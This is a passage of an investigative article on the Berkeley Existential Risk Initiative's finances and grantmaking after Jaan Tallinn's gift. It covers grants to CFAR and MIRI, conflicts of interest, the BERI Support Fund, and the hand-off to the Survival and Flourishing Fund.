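| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $100,000 | |
| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
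| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | LessWrong 2.0, a new version of an online forum about reasoning and AI |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |

The total is $1,375,000, of which CFAR got $1 million. This is surprising for a programme about existential risk, because CFAR ran workshops on reasoning and did not mainly do research on AI. The case for funding it has to be indirect. Better reasoning might help the people who work on these risks, or bring more capable people into the field, but this is harder to check than whether MIRI published useful research.

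The first four grants came before Tallinn's documented gift, so they can be linked to his money only by inference. The two December grants came in the same month as the gift, and it isn't clear which came first. The $905,000 that BERI granted in early 2018 was very probably his, since there is no record of any other donation on that scale to the grants programme. No source links any of these nine grants to him by name.

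### How quickly BERI spent the money

BERI spent far more than it raised for three years after the gift, according to Civic Intelligence:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $8.28 million | $0.67 million | $7.61 million |
| 2018 | $1.67 million | $3.84 million | $5.44 million |
| 2019 | $0.86 million | $3.51 million | $2.86 million |
| 2020 | $1.95 million | $2.80 million | $2.00 million |

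BERI's net assets fell by $5.6 million between the end of 2017 and the end of 2020, slightly more than the December gift. BERI therefore seems to have used Tallinn's money within about three years.

The grant schedules in BERI's full 2018 and 2019 returns should show how much went to regranting and how much to services. Until someone checks them, other figures allow a rough estimate. The listed grants for 2017 came to $470,000. If BERI recorded them all that year, they made up 70% of its expenses and left less than $200,000 for everything else.

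Intellispect lists 18 grants from BERI between 2018 and 2022, totalling $5,923,837. BERI's grants of every kind came to $605,082 in 2021, according to Civic Intelligence, and it gave US organisations $91,121 in 2022. So at least $5.2 million of the total must date from 2018 to 2020, when BERI spent $10.1 million. About half of its spending in those years was therefore regranting to organisations, not counting any grants to individuals.

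BERI spent much less on services. In a call for new collaborators during the COVID-19 pandemic, it put its support for university groups since 2017 at "over $1 million". It had spent $8.0 million in total by the end of 2019. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, and the smaller one may leave out BERI's overheads, but they suggest that only a modest share of the money went to the work BERI was founded to do.

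CFAR remained a major recipient. Impala, an online database of grantmakers, lists CFAR's total from BERI as $1.7 million but gives no dates. That is at least $600,000 more than the known BERI grants to CFAR, so BERI probably gave CFAR more money after spring 2018.

### Who checked the grants

On 19 October 2017, before the large gift arrived, Critch published a post on BERI's blog about oversight, "getting things done", growth and ethics. Timelines Wiki traces the post's section on ethics to his earlier posts about deserving trust.

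The first of those earlier posts used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a very reliable predictor. You can take a closed box alone or with a second box that holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the $1,000. Critch also discussed a version with transparent boxes, in which you can see the million before you choose. Taking both boxes then looks like an easy way to get an extra $1,000, but people who would do that rarely find the million there.

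A donor is in roughly the predictor's position, because he pays first and must guess how the grantmaker will behave afterwards. Critch's second post, subtitled "It's not about reputation", ended with his wish to be "deserving of the implicit trust" that societies and institutions had placed in him and his colleagues. This is a good standard for a person to hold himself to, but it doesn't help outsiders much because they can't see whether he meets it.

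In January 2018, BERI also set up a second charity, the BERI Support Fund. According to Timelines Wiki, this created more oversight of grantmaking, but an editor of the timeline added "(how?)", and the fund's tax returns are not very reassuring on that point.

The fund was a "Type I supporting organization", according to the copy of its 2018 tax return on Civic Intelligence. Such a charity supports another charity, which controls it. BERI could appoint most of the fund's directors, and its staff did most of the fund's administration. Critch was both president of the fund and head of BERI. The fund was hardly an independent check on him, although its other two directors could have questioned his choices.

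The fund offered more protection against donors because its founding purpose was to benefit charities that none of its donors controlled, so a donor could not properly use it to finance a charity he controlled. The fund may also have been a response to Tallinn's worry about his share of BERI's funding. Supporting organisations don't have to pass the public support test, so a large gift that the fund received and granted out itself would not have lowered BERI's share of public support. No source gives this as the reason for the fund, but it would explain why BERI wanted a second charity under its own control.

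The fund received property worth $1,532,801 in 2018 and sold it that year at a loss of $19,423. It reported the gift only as "in-kind property" from an unnamed donor. The gift could have been cryptocurrency from Tallinn, especially as the fund's only reported foreign activity was fundraising in Europe. But the fund also reported receiving something from a related organisation, most likely BERI, which may have been part of the $300 it got in cash or the property itself.

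The fund made no grants in 2018. It spent about $1.10 million in 2019, according to Civic Intelligence, whose page doesn't list the recipients. By the start of 2021 it had $16,680 left, which it gave to BERI that December. Critch signed the fund's final tax return in April 2022.

### Critch's ties to the recipients

Critch co-founded CFAR, the largest known recipient, and was a research fellow at MIRI until 2017, the year MIRI got its first grant. In April 2018 BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative, and Anna Salamon of CFAR joined BERI as a volunteer to manage it. BERI didn't name any specific activities in the announcement.

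Tallinn also had a tie to a grantee, as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. If he paid for BERI's first grants, which nobody has shown, some of his money went through BERI to the institute.

BERI's formal safeguard is the conflict-of-interest policy in its bylaws, which BERI links to from its transparency page. The Support Fund described its own policy in more detail. Directors, officers and key employees had to sign it every year, disclose any financial interests and family relationships that might cause a conflict, and submit to an annual review of those disclosures. None of the returns from 2018 to 2024 that Civic Intelligence lists shows Critch taking pay from either charity.

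These rules are reasonable protection against someone profiting from a grant, and there is no sign that Critch did. But a person who helped build an organisation may think too well of it, and a rule about money and family wouldn't necessarily cover that. It isn't known whether Critch stepped aside when BERI considered CFAR.

The best defence of BERI is that the field was tiny. Almost anyone who knew enough to judge MIRI or CFAR in 2017 had worked with their staff, and a stranger might have chosen worse. Tallinn was working with Critch on his giving and presumably knew his history, so he could allow for it. The ties don't make the grants bad, but they make BERI's approval weak evidence that CFAR was the best place for $1 million. A published explanation from an outside reviewer would have been much stronger evidence.

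### Grants to individuals

BERI used a more formal process when it began funding individuals in 2018. It announced a first round of "Project Grants", with a budget of $750,000, for people who needed less supervision than a typical contractor. Someone working full-time could receive up to $300,000 a year, including at most $150,000 in salary. BERI prorated both limits for part-time work, so someone working one day a week could receive up to $60,000 a year.

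An anonymous committee of at least three people would rank the applications, and BERI would fund projects from the top of the list until the budget ran out. At least 21% of the committee had to come from outside BERI, which meant at least one person on a committee of three or four. Anonymity protected the members from lobbying, but it also stopped applicants from finding out whether a member had ties to a rival.

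BERI would assign an investigator to each project and could ask for its money back from a failed project if it saw neither a strong effort nor useful lessons. A commenter objected that this threat might undo much of the programme's value, since people take on risky projects more readily when they feel financially secure. BERI replied that it expected several projects to fail and would probably almost never use the power. It offered anyone who was nervous regular check-ins or a clear agreement in advance on what counted as a strong effort.

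There is stronger evidence that Tallinn's money funded this programme than that it funded the early grants. BERI later confirmed that he had funded a competition for individuals in autumn 2018. This was probably the same round, because applications closed in June and BERI planned to start notifying the winners by the end of August.

### The hand-off in 2019

In August 2019 BERI announced that it would stop handling Tallinn's grants to charities and pass the work to one or more separate teams. Critch would oversee the move and probably go on advising Tallinn independently. BERI would keep the individual grants connected to its collaborations, and it hadn't decided whether to ask Tallinn to pay for more competitions.

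The announcement did not include a reason. BERI may have wanted to concentrate on its services to research groups, or to depend less on one donor. Separating those services from grantmaking also made sense because a charity that does both in the same small field will often be judging its own clients or their competitors.

The main successor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's grants programme for organisations. That money came from Tallinn, making this the clearest known case of his donations to BERI paying for a particular grant. The grant was equal to more than half of BERI's total expenses that year. According to Impala, BERI gave $2.5 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where SFF keeps a donor-advised fund, so the SFF grant probably makes up most of that figure.

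SFF works differently from BERI's old programme. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects and evaluates applications, then recommends grants to donors, who mostly pay for them directly or through donor-advised funds. Most of the money does not have to pass through SFF's accounts. A changing group of independent assessors makes the recommendations. They consider each donor's priorities but can support applications that fall outside them.

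This provides better oversight than the Support Fund did, since the assessors change and BERI doesn't appoint them. But Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop its selection process, and in 2026 he was still BERI's volunteer president. BERI now applies to a body that its own president set up, so it matters a good deal that the assessors are independent.

The sums have also grown. SFF first estimated that its main 2026 round would distribute $14 million to $28 million, but later expected $63.64 million, more than twelve times Tallinn's December gift. BERI's recommendation was $549,000 of general support, from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz together, and CFAR's was $5,000.

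### BERI after the grants programme

BERI took until 2022 to finish closing the programme. That year it completed its last grants to individuals and passed the leftover money to other organisations, according to its tax return on Intellispect. It gave $70,125 to CFAR for Lightcone Infrastructure, the group that runs LessWrong, and $20,996 to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs for "Survival and Flourishing". These sums seem to be what was left of the Bay Area initiative and the grants programme.

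BERI's university work had meanwhile grown. During the pandemic, it reported about $1 million in support for university groups. In a call for collaborators issued after its annual report for 2022, it put the figure at over $6 million.

In 2024 BERI had revenue of $5.76 million, expenses of $7.57 million and 36 employees, according to Civic Intelligence. It covered the shortfall from savings and ended the year with $4.31 million. Its largest programme cost $3.73 million and provided free services to research groups at seven universities, including Berkeley, Oxford and MIT. BERI spent another $3.22 million on ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), a ten-week programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

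BERI still passes on a lot of money. Grants made up a third of its 2024 expenses, and $1.52 million of them went to MATS Research, the charity that runs the scholars programme. But much of this probably isn't regranting in the old sense. BERI now offers fiscal sponsorship, which means it receives and manages money for projects that have no charitable status of their own. The donor has usually chosen the project already, and BERI handles the accounts, contracts and payroll. In SFF's 2026 round, BERI was the receiving charity for about $3.0 million, not counting some extra sums that SFF marks separately. More than four fifths of that $3.0 million was for named projects rather than BERI's general budget.

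BERI reports on its 2026 home page that it has supported more than 150 groups and projects and over 550 people, and has spent more than $33 million on its programmes since 2017. The spending figure is believable, since its tax returns show total expenses, including overheads, of $31.2 million up to the end of 2024.
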